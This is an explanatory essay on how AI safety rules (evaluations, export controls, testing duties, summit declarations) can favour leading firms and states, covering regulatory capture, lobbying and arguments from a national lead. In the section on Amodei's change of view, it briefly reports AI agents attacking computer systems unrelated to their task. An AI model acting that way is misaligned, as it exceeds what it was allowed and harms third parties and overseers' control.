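# AI safety rules as instruments of competitive advantage between states and firms

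## What safety rules are and how they can favour one competitor

Since about 2023, governments and companies have written many rules to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm. A safety rule is any law, standard, test, licence condition or declared commitment that its author justifies as a way to prevent such harm. The gravest concern is catastrophic risk, which is the chance of mass harm, for example from AI-aided biological or cyber attacks or from loss of human control over AI.

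Many of those who write AI safety rules also compete in AI. The AI powers are the states and companies that can build the most capable AI or withhold it from others, above all the United States, China and their leading developers. These developers include the American firms OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Z.ai. The AI powers compete to produce frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A rule that one of them proposes may reduce danger, but it may also burden the proposer less than everyone else.

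Four kinds of rule account for most of the argument.

- Government evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. In April 2026, for instance, the US government's testing centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, according to NIST, the American standards agency that houses the centre.
- Export controls require a government licence before goods, software or access pass to foreigners. Since October 2022 companies have needed an American licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China.
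- Testing duties oblige developers to check their own models, and some proposals would also limit open-weight models, whose numerical parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can download, run and modify them. The European Union's AI Act makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models evaluate them and reduce serious risks.
- Summit declarations are joint statements by governments. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI.

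The American testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the second half of 2026. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute.

### Five ways to gain from a rule

Safety rules can favour large firms most simply through fixed costs. Suppose compliance costs every firm 20 million dollars a year for testers, lawyers, record-keeping and outside auditors. That is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with revenue of 10 billion dollars but 40% for one with 50 million, which few young companies could pay without new investors. This can happen without anyone intending it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a summary of work by the economist Sam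 Peltzman, gives two older cases: American drug approval, whose costs large established firms bear more easily than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the market. Peltzman accepts that such rules may still do good on balance.

A rule can also fit the way its author already works. Consider a duty to monitor how customers use a model. A company that runs its model on its own computers sees every request and can suspend a suspicious account. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people use it once they have downloaded it, so the duty rules out releasing models this way. The economist Bruce Yandle describes an American precedent in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999). The Clean Air Act of 1977 required costly scrubbers, devices that clean smoke, at every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned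 clean coal. Producers of dirty eastern coal welcomed the requirement because it removed the advantage of low-sulphur western coal. A cap on emissions would have let plants choose between scrubbers and cleaner coal. The equivalent for AI would limit the dangerous help a model gives and let the developer choose how to meet the limit. If no open-weight model could meet even that limit, the rule would exclude them because of the danger they pose rather than because of how it was drafted.

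Thresholds let whoever writes a rule choose more precisely which competitors it burdens. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model. A rule-writer whose own models fall just below the threshold avoids duties that a particular rival must meet, while one that can easily afford compliance may prefer a low threshold that also covers small firms. George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), found similar line-drawing in the rules that Texas and Louisiana applied to trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks serving two or more railway stations, and so competing with the railway, could carry 7,000 pounds, while those serving only one station, and so not competing with it, could carry 14,000. Concern for the road surface does not explain why the trucks that competed with the railway had the lower limit.

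Who controls the testing also matters, because the tester chooses the tasks, the models for comparison and when to publish. Under the mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre evaluates dangers such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons. It also assesses "adversary" systems and the state of international competition, and works to secure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. When CAISSI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, NIST quoted Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, as saying that "American AI dominates". The statement shows that the government saw a commercial use for the measurements, though it doesn't establish whether they were accurate.

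Finally, a rule can deny a rival something it needs. *Exclusion and Antitrust* describes the allegation that in 1914 the aluminium producer Alcoa paid electric utilities to withhold power from competing producers, so that they would find it harder to make aluminium and Alcoa could charge more for its own. In AI, advanced chips are the obvious input to withhold, and export controls are the obvious way to do it. Rivals can also use a leading model's outputs as an input through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually more capable, model. A ban on distillation would protect against copies that might lack the original model's safeguards, and it would also protect the leader's investment.

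### Raising rivals' costs

Economists call these methods raising rivals' costs, which means gaining an advantage by supporting a rule, or taking some other step, that burdens competitors more than oneself. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a firm might prefer this to predatory pricing, in which it sells at a loss until competitors give up. Predatory pricing loses money now in the hope of profits later, and a large firm loses it faster than its smaller victim. Raising a rival's costs brings gains at once, even if the rival stays in business, because a rival with higher costs sells less. The step is often hard to reverse, which makes the threat believable. A compulsory product standard, for example, may shut rivals out while costing its backer almost nothing.

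Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors that take the market price as given. The dominant firm chooses its output *x* and the strength *a* of its cost-raising strategy so as to maximise

*px* − *C*(*x*, *a*), where *x* = *D*(*p*) − *S*(*p*, *a*).

Here *p* is the price, *C* the dominant firm's total cost, *D* the amount customers buy at that price and *S* the amount the fringe supplies. A higher *a* makes production more expensive for the fringe, so *S* shrinks and the dominant firm gets more of the market. The strategy is profitable if the price at which the dominant firm can sell its original output rises by more than the firm's average cost.

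The price rises less when customers respond to it more strongly. Suppose a one-dollar price increase leads the fringe to produce *s* more units and customers to buy *d* fewer. If a rule adds *m* dollars to the fringe's cost of making one more unit, the price at which the dominant firm can sell the same output rises by *m* × *s*/(*s* + *d*). If *m* is 10 dollars and *s* equals *d*, the price rises by 5 dollars, and a dominant firm whose average cost has risen by 2 dollars gains 3 dollars per unit. If *d* is instead nine times *s*, the price rises by only 1 dollar and the same firm loses 1 dollar per unit. A costly safety rule is therefore a poor way for a dominant firm to gain an advantage when customers can easily do without the product.

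The 20 million dollars a year in the earlier example is a fixed cost, so it does not change the cost of serving one more customer. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that most of the early theory dealt with variable costs. A fixed cost harms rivals by driving some out of the market and discouraging others from entering, a possibility that Salop and Scheffman allow for.

Their model also leaves out the benefits of safety. In it, a strategy that raises costs and prices without increasing demand for the product must leave society worse off. But a rule that prevents an AI-aided epidemic helps millions of people who never bought the product, and any assessment of the rule must weigh that benefit against the higher costs it imposes on a competitor.

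### Capture, and the company that moral campaigners keep

Regulatory capture is industry influence that turns regulation to private benefit against the public interest. The best-known form of the idea is Stigler's thesis that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry". Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler asked why American oil refiners sought limits on imports, which cost consumers 5 billion dollars a year or more, when they might have asked for cash. His answer was that they would have to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner. Industries with political power therefore tend to want control over entry, which a licence or compulsory test can provide.

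Stigler's evidence only weakly supported his thesis. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where railway journeys were longer, and took this as a sign of railway influence, since trucks threatened railways mainly on short routes. Carrigan and Coglianese note that railway journeys may also be longer in thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people. A legislature that cared only about the public might therefore have set the same limits. Political influence also does not always favour the largest firms. The original oil import quotas gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, and the largest 3.8%.

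Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for much stricter proof of regulatory capture. Anyone alleging it should make a falsifiable claim about what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from that and towards the industry's interests, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted in ways that plausibly caused it. Profit alone is weak evidence, because almost any rule benefits someone. They also separate strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no rule or a new one, from weak capture, in which special interests reduce a rule's benefits without eliminating them. Weak capture is a reason to repair an AI safety rule, while strong capture may be a reason to abolish it.

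This kind of influence seldom works without a respectable cause. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) named the theory after two groups that supported laws closing American bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close. While reviewing costly regulations as a government economist, Yandle had been surprised to find that industry representatives did not always want them removed.

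Baptists and bootleggers want different things from the same law, and its details can show the difference. Yandle wrote in 1999 that bootleggers wanted limits on legal Sunday sales and would gain nothing from a ban on Sunday drinking. Rules that prescribe a technology and clauses that exempt existing producers are clues to an alliance between the two groups. States can also act as bootleggers. In the climate negotiations that followed the Kyoto protocol of 1997, the European Union resisted letting the United States meet its target cheaply by buying emission credits abroad, and Yandle read this as an attempt to raise a rival's costs. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies the theory to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many of the campaigners are sincere and that a company may share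 their fears, which means the same person can be both a Baptist and a bootlegger.

### How trade law separates safety from protection

Long before AI, governments faced this problem with rules on food, toys and cars that also kept out foreign goods. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* lets member countries protect health, safety and national security but forbids a "disguised restriction on international trade". Under the main test, in Article 2.2, a technical regulation must not restrict trade more than a legitimate objective requires, taking into account the harm that could follow if the objective were not met. Judges therefore consider whether the aim is legitimate, whether the measure contributes to it, and whether a less restrictive measure would contribute as much. They do not need to find a bad motive, because the article covers unnecessary obstacles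 to trade whether or not the country intended them.

Other provisions address particular ways of gaining an advantage. Article 2.1 requires equal treatment for similar foreign and domestic products. Article 2.8 favours rules that set a level of performance over rules that prescribe a design, and the objection to the scrubber rule is that it prescribed a design. Article 5.1 extends equal treatment to testing and bars tests stricter than needed to give confidence that a product complies.

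A dispute over cigarettes shows how a rule can pass one part of this examination and fail another. In 2009 the United States banned flavoured cigarettes to discourage young smokers, but exempted menthol. The exemption spared the home industry, since most menthol cigarettes came from American factories, while most clove cigarettes came from Indonesia. *The Tobacco Control Act's Ban of Clove Cigarettes and the WTO* (Smith, 2012) reports that the WTO panel rejected Indonesia's claim under Article 2.2 because the ban's aim was legitimate and Indonesia had not shown that a milder measure would cut youth smoking as well. The United States still lost under Article 2.1, because menthol masks the harshness of smoke just as clove does and there was no good health reason to exempt it.

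Trade law is more useful for thinking about AI rules than for settling disputes over them. *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* (Ko, 2026), an article by a South Korean trade official on the AI Act and the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, argues that the agreement's negotiators had fixed, tangible goods in mind, whereas AI is partly a service and keeps changing. The agreement also excludes governments' specifications for their own purchases. In one respect, it adds to the competition. Under Article 2.5, a safety regulation that follows an international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, so a country that shapes the standard gains legal cover for its own rules.

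### Three questions and two tests

Debates about AI rules tend to conflate three questions: why the author proposed the rule, how it affects the author's rivals, and how it affects catastrophic risk. The answer to one does not settle the others. A company that sincerely fears AI-aided weapons can draft a rule that ruins small developers who pose no such danger, and a cynical company can back a rule that stops an attack. Even a rule that slows a rival may raise or lower the risk, since much depends on whether that rival was more careful than the firms that remain.

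The questions also need different evidence. Letters, lobbying and timing are evidence about motive. Compliance costs and firms leaving the market are evidence about the effect on rivals. Assessing the effect on catastrophic risk requires knowing which dangerous act the rule makes harder, and whether the people who might commit that act could do it another way.

One test of motive in a rivalry is whether the state or firm proposing a rule would accept it if it were behind its competitors. Leaders rarely have to answer that question, but the lead in AI changes hands. According to the R Street Institute, five or six companies have held it in turn, with about ten more close behind. A developer fails the test if it demands licensing while it leads but calls the same licensing needless once a competitor overtakes it.

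A safety rule may apply to everyone and still require nothing new of the firm that drafted it, so a useful test is whether the rule changes the drafter's own conduct. Passing this test does not prove good faith, because Salop and Scheffman show that higher costs for a whole industry can raise its profits where newcomers cannot enter and customers cannot easily do without the product. A rule that fails the test may still improve safety. American controls on chip exports cost American chip makers some sales, but they leave American AI developers free to use the same chips, so on this test they look like an instrument of competition. Whether they also lower catastrophic risk depends on what Chinese developers would have done with the chips and on what they do without them.

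## The view that safety rules mainly protect leading firms and states

Some investors, officials and academics believe that AI safety rules mostly serve the companies and governments that are already ahead. When a leading developer supports a rule, these critics presume it protects the developer and want proof that it also protects the public. Free-market critics want fewer rules, while academic critics of corporate power want stronger rules, with companies less involved in writing them.

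### The free-market case

The American venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made the free-market version of this argument in a 2024 article for the Wall Street Journal. It wrote that companies argue for AI regulation in the name of safety, but the "true purpose is to suppress open-source innovation and deter competitive startups". The Department of Homeland Security had just appointed a 22-member AI Safety and Security Board. No member came from a start-up, and the smallest organisation on the board was worth about a billion dollars. All the AI companies on it publicly favoured stronger rules for AI models.

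According to the article, a large company might also praise open models and still want to restrict them, because it can use open research for free and knows that legal duties will begin once an open model becomes good enough to compete. a16z compares this with the 1990s and early 2000s, when Microsoft questioned the security of Linux, a free rival to its own operating system. Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, asked why code by "some hacker in China" should have a better pedigree than code from a controlled process. Linux now runs much of the internet.

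The comparison has a weakness, which a16z's article points to by quoting Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Once a developer has released an open model, Hassabis said, "you have no real recourse to pull it back". Programmers can fix a flaw in Linux and send the fix to everyone, but nobody can recall the copies of a model that turns out to help people make weapons. a16z also has a financial interest, since it invests in start-ups and many start-ups build products on open models. That doesn't refute its argument, just as Microsoft's interest didn't prove that Linux was secure.

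The R Street Institute suggests why AI companies might want protection now. The quality-adjusted price of generative AI has fallen by about 80% since 2023, and firms under that kind of pressure often turn to the state for relief. AI companies may also expect harsher rules if they don't help draft them. Large companies have already paid to set up lobbying operations, while companies that do not yet exist have no lobbyists. Legislators who lack expertise then ask the firms they mean to regulate for help, which a shorter R Street Institute article says results in "guardrails that double as moats". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly accuses large technology platforms of turning "public fears into private moats".

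R Street's remedy is private governance, in which insurers, certifiers and voluntary standards bodies would compete to vouch for AI products, and any that gave false assurances would lose customers. It cites insurance companies and credit-rating agencies as models. The rating agencies are a poor model because, before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed, while collecting fees from the banks that sold them. Private governance also works best when the buyer bears the harm. A company that buys an AI system will pay for assurance that the system won't lose its data, but it has much less reason to pay for protecting strangers from an epidemic.

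### David Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as the White House's adviser on AI, applied the free-market view to Anthropic, writing that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He was answering a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

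A week later Anthropic's chief executive replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). The statement defended the company's support for SB 53, a Californian law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols for frontier models. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

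The exemption is a good answer to the complaint about fixed costs. If a duty cost 20 million dollars a year, as in the earlier example, a company just above the threshold would pay 4% of its revenue and a company below it would pay nothing. Publishing a protocol should cost far less than 20 million. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, had similarly recommended that June that a law on frontier AI cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A growing company does reach the threshold at about the time it starts to worry the leaders, as a16z predicted. But a company that can build more powerful models can also do more damage, so a threshold like this one would make sense even if no incumbent had asked for it.

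Amodei's point about customers is weaker. A start-up that builds a medical service on Anthropic's model is a customer, but one that trains its own model or offers an open one is a competitor. Anthropic could depend on start-ups as customers and still gain from rules that burdened those competing with it.

The exemption also does not protect larger rivals from a rule that requires what Anthropic already does. A former congressional staffer told Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that a large company may want its existing practices written into law so that it avoids new spending while competitors have to catch up. Anthropic published its own safety policy in 2023, two years before it supported SB 53. The law therefore required little new of Anthropic, although it made the practice harder to drop later.

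Sacks's claim about the states is an exaggeration. The R Street Institute, which shares his worry, counts more than 1,500 AI bills in state legislatures within a year, far more than one company could have inspired. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Anthropic had opposed the ban, but so had many other organisations, and the margin suggests that state regulation had support well beyond the company's allies.

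### Academic critics of corporate power

Academic critics agree that companies have too much say over AI policy, but they mostly fear that the companies will use it to weaken the law. *AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli and colleagues, 2025) calls for an openly anti-capitalist policy, with democratic control over the infrastructure AI depends on. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) asks policymakers to treat corporate influence as an emergency. It calls for binding rules for contacts between officials and industry, more disclosure, and audits by people the companies do not pay.

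Birhane and colleagues also accuse governments of taking part. They point to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who first called for simpler rules and later for deregulation, and to officials who own shares in companies they oversee. Free-market critics rarely apply the same suspicion to their own governments. The a16z article that casts doubt on Microsoft's talk of security also urges the United States to "do everything in its power to prevent China from dominating" AI.

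### What interviews and news reports can measure

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They gave the interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. The answers concern American policy, though four interviewees worked in Europe or Britain.

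| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it, of 17 | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer which problems officials discuss, for example by warning of an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Hold private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund research and supply the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold facts about their models or publicise the favourable ones |
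| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Rely on officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Pay for sponsored articles and host events with news outlets |

Most of the interviewees feared that this influence would produce weak rules or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, self-regulation in place of law, and attempts to raise the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act so that the law would cover fewer models. One described an effort to move duties from the developers of general-purpose models to deployers, the businesses that put those models to use. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) suggests that this could do harm. In its formal model, a weak standard that applies only to the specialists who adapt a general-purpose system can leave the final product less safe than no standard would, while suitable standards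 for both creators and specialists improve both safety and performance.

Only three interviewees discussed the free-market critics' main charge, that AI policy is used against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One said that developers were not trying to build regulatory moats because they had not yet found a way to make money from their products. That reason no longer holds, since by Amodei's account Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from 1 billion to 7 billion dollars in nine months of 2025. The other said that worries about barriers to entry make little sense when training a model costs a billion dollars, since that expense already keeps most newcomers out. This is still true for companies building frontier models from scratch, but much less so for those adapting someone else's open-weight model.

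Birhane and colleagues looked for mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles. Seven experts met weekly for ten months and listed 27 such mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to hype, and pairs of researchers then checked the articles for them. Of the articles, 25 came from a collection that colleagues had shared with one another, and 75 came from Reuters coverage around the EU's negotiations over the AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The researchers found 249 instances. The most common involved shaping public debate and evading the law. Companies disregarded existing laws in 17% of the articles and misinterpreted them in 14%.

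When the articles reported a justification, it was nearly always an argument for less regulation. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16% of the articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15%. Appeals to the national interest came next, followed by appeals to competitiveness at 12%. The laws that companies evaded concerned competition, privacy, copyright and labour, so the study offers little evidence about rules against catastrophic risk.

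Its counts also depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the shared collection but in only 3% of those from Reuters. The counts depend on the readers' judgement as well. Before they discussed their differences, the two readers of an article chose exactly the same mechanisms in 21 cases and had none in common in 35. Birhane and colleagues say that they do not show whether any of these mechanisms changed a regulation.

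Wei and colleagues, like Carpenter and Moss, count influence as capture only if the resulting policy harms the public. Most of their interviewees did not think that American AI policy was captured in early 2024. Capture is hard to prove when people disagree about what the public interest requires, and the interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Nearly all of them wanted to prevent harm, but they disagreed about other goals, such as innovation and competitiveness. Wei and colleagues also list a16z and OpenAI among the firms whose talk of capture seems to serve their own interests.

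### Is AI especially easy to capture?

In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Metcalf (2025) argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* lists Metcalf's reasons: AI changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three are true of AI, but they do not always help the leading firms.

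Because AI changes quickly, regulators rely on companies to tell them what is new, which gives the companies repeated chances to seek changes to the rules. The fast pace also means that any advantage they win is shorter-lived. A licence designed around this year's leading model may fit a competitor's model better next year, so a company that expects to fall behind has reason to hesitate before asking for one.

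Companies' greater knowledge of their AI systems is a stronger reason for concern. Wei and colleagues heard that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. They also heard that companies like to turn political arguments into technical ones. The former congressional staffer compared debating companies on technical details to debating the military over its own statistics. But a company can use this advantage to play down a danger as easily as to exaggerate one. Some safety rules also reduce the advantage. SB 53, for example, makes developers publish information that regulators would otherwise have to request. The knowledge gap is therefore a good reason to require disclosure, but not to oppose safety rules in general.

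A few rich companies can organise more easily than thousands of small ones, but this produces rules that favour them only if they want the same thing. Since 2025, the leading AI companies have spent heavily on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation.

### Money on both sides

The number of American lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and industry employed 85% of them, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite. The larger sums now go into elections. Birhane and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Silicon Valley pledged 200 million dollars in August 2025 to new super PACs, political groups that can spend without limit as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs backed by OpenAI and a16z set out to block state-level AI rules and punish the legislators behind them.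 Anthropic, by contrast, announced in February 2026 that it was giving 20 million dollars to a group in Public First, a network that favours regulation.

In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from federal election records that Leading the Future and Public First together spent 50.7 million dollars in the 2026 primaries. They spent 21.3 million of this on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature and who lost in June. Leading the Future's money came largely from an OpenAI executive and from investors in OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing the same analysis, reports that by 26 October Leading the Future had spent another 7.4 million on the general election and still held 34 million across its network.

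This money does not reliably buy results. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost in November, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the outcome a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Bores said after losing that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

The spending makes it hard to argue that leading companies, as a group, want safety regulation. In 2024 a16z cited public statements by the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft as evidence that these companies did. Yet Wei and colleagues found that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private. Since then, an OpenAI executive has joined a16z in funding the campaign against state rules. In July 2026 Google, OpenAI and Microsoft also signed a letter against restrictions on open-weight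 models, while Amodei denied ever advocating a ban, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports.

A defender of the free-market view could answer that OpenAI opposes state laws because it hopes for a federal law it can shape. That may be true, but Anthropic also says it prefers a federal law. If both supporting and opposing a rule count as signs of capture, no position a company takes could count as evidence against the theory. A more defensible version would be that each company supports the rules it can meet cheaply and opposes the rest, which can be checked one rule at a time.

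### What the view predicts

The view predicts that government testers will concentrate on foreign and open-weight models and keep the most embarrassing results about domestic companies private. It would be much weaker if a government centre published a serious failure in a leading domestic model and the developer lost sales as a result. Academic critics would also ask who designed the tests, because one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees complained that companies promote measurements that miss the larger harms.

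If this view is right, export rules should follow commercial advantage more closely than danger. A government would deny its rivals the inputs they need, spare its own AI developers, and relax the controls when its chip makers lost too much money. In his statement, Amodei defends chip controls mainly as a way to keep America's lead in AI, which shows how easily safety and competitive aims mix. Controls that also held back the country's own developers would be hard to reconcile with this view.

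Free-market critics predict testing duties that copy leading companies' existing procedures, and limits on open-weight models that begin once those models threaten the leaders' sales. Academic critics instead predict vague duties that companies assess for themselves, with exemptions for whoever lobbied hardest. Both groups would have trouble explaining a duty that forced a leading company to delay a profitable model.

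If this view is right, summit declarations would contain promises that the signatories already keep, and would leave the details to standards bodies, where large companies can afford to send the most staff. Free-market critics would expect the promises to become requirements for newcomers, while academic critics would expect them to stay voluntary and give governments an excuse to delay legislation.

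## The view that states should write safety rules for national advantage

Many officials and foreign-policy analysts think competitive advantage is a good reason to write a safety rule, while critics of the leading AI companies count it against one. The officials and analysts expect some country's standards to spread around the world, along with its products and political values, and they would prefer that country to be their own. The United States, China and the European Union each have a version of this argument.

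### The American version

The Trump administration published its version of this view in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*, which urged the country to "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world". The plan's opening lines, reproduced in *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary by the Washington think tank CNAS, give the reasoning: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". On this account, standards follow exports. For example, a health ministry that runs its hospitals on American chips and models will probably use American testing methods too, because its engineers already know them.

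On the same day, President Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14320* (2025), which seeks worldwide adoption of American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models" through an export programme. The Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages and gives them 90 days to respond. Each package combines hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity measures and applications for fields such as healthcare and farming, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025). A group chaired by the Secretary of State then coordinates loans, loan guarantees and risk insurance for the winners, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The government is to help with deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements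 and standards", a phrase from the Action Plan quoted in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, so cheap finance depends on accepting American rules.

Those rules could reduce some dangers, for instance by making it harder to steal a model or divert chips. But the package as the White House describes it includes no test of whether a model helps people make weapons. In this programme, "standards" mostly means technical and security requirements that make American products work together and keep them out of rivals' hands.

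The plan's diplomatic passages are aimed partly at regulation itself. The administration wanted to "counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies", as PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans* reports, and it complained that Chinese companies were shaping standards for facial recognition and that international bodies were recommending burdensome rules. It also brought its own political preferences into American standards by telling NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks.

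In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that if Chinese standards spread, Chinese companies will find it easier to export their models, while American companies will face higher costs and political dilemmas. For example, if a country required every chatbot to pass a Chinese-style test of political content, a Chinese developer would already comply, but an American one would have to build a censored version or leave the market. A think tank under China's industry ministry has published such a test, a safety benchmark with a "sensitive politics" category that covers territorial sovereignty and major national policies. Wong and Fedasiuk want Washington to take part in multilateral talks on AI, which it has tended to avoid, so that Beijing does not write the rules unopposed.

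Wong and Fedasiuk have good evidence about what Chinese standards contain but less about whether other countries adopt them. They point to the rapid spread of cheap Chinese open-weight models, but a company in Nairobi that downloads one does not submit to China's registration rules and can retrain the model to discuss Taiwan. Their argument is also only loosely connected to catastrophic risk, because an American standard lowers that risk only if the American government wants a demanding one. Wong and Fedasiuk describe Washington's traditional approach as light-touch, though they think this may change now that Anthropic's Mythos model has proved able to exploit previously unknown software flaws on a large scale.

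### The argument from the lead

A different argument links advantage directly to safety, since a country that is well ahead can slow down and test. Anthropic holds that democracies must lead in AI and can then shape the rules for it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes a longer American lead over China "to buy more time to manage risks". *The Adolescence of Technology*, an early 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gives the most detailed version of the argument, which has five premises.

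1. Somebody will build powerful AI whatever any one company or group of countries decides. If democratic countries stopped, authoritarian ones would carry on.
2. An authoritarian government with the most powerful AI could watch and repress its own people far more thoroughly and perhaps conquer others. Its lead might also grow, because each generation of AI helps to build the next.
3. Democracies can hold such governments back for a few years by denying them chips and the equipment for making chips.
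4. The delay gives democracies a buffer, which they can "spend" on building AI more carefully while still winning comfortably.
5. Laws and industry standards can keep companies inside the democracies from using up the buffer by racing one another.

At that time Amodei expected the buffer to allow only "a slight moderation" in the pace of development, but by September he wanted a greater slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of AI agents, in an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian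 governments. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026), in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国*, reported that Amodei would still let democracies slow down only as far as they could while staying ahead of China, and that he also wanted tighter limits on chips, distillation and access to model weights.

The first premise is hard to dispute for single companies, since several are close behind the leader. The second has drawn more criticism. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but considers the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI did become powerful enough to make these irrelevant, the American government might no longer control it. Amodei partly anticipates this by listing democracies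 that are competitive in AI as the most worrying group after the Chinese Communist Party, because they could turn the same tools on their own citizens.

### How much time a lead can buy

The fourth premise depends on simple arithmetic. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and both countries normally advance at the same speed. If the leader slows to a fraction *r* of that speed for *T* months, it reaches every later level of capability (1 − *r*)*T* months later than it otherwise would. If the follower does not slow down, the lead shrinks by the same amount, so the delay cannot exceed *L* months without the leader falling behind. At half speed, an eight-month lead would last 16 months and give the leader eight extra months.

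China's best models trail American ones by "several months or more", according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. By Brookings' measure, the present lead is probably too short to provide that extra time.

The leader might be able to delay for longer than its lead without being overtaken if the follower slowed down as well. Followers learn from the leader's published research and train on its models' outputs, so a slower leader gives them less to copy. If the lead is *L* and a fraction *c* of the leader's slowdown passes through to the follower, the longest possible delay rises from *L* to *L*/(1 − *c*). With an eight-month lead, a one-year delay requires a third of the slowdown to pass through, and a two-year delay requires two thirds. *America First*, a newsletter article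 that calls its own reasoning speculative, suggests that slower American laboratories would probably slow open models elsewhere. Nobody has measured *c* well enough to plan around it.

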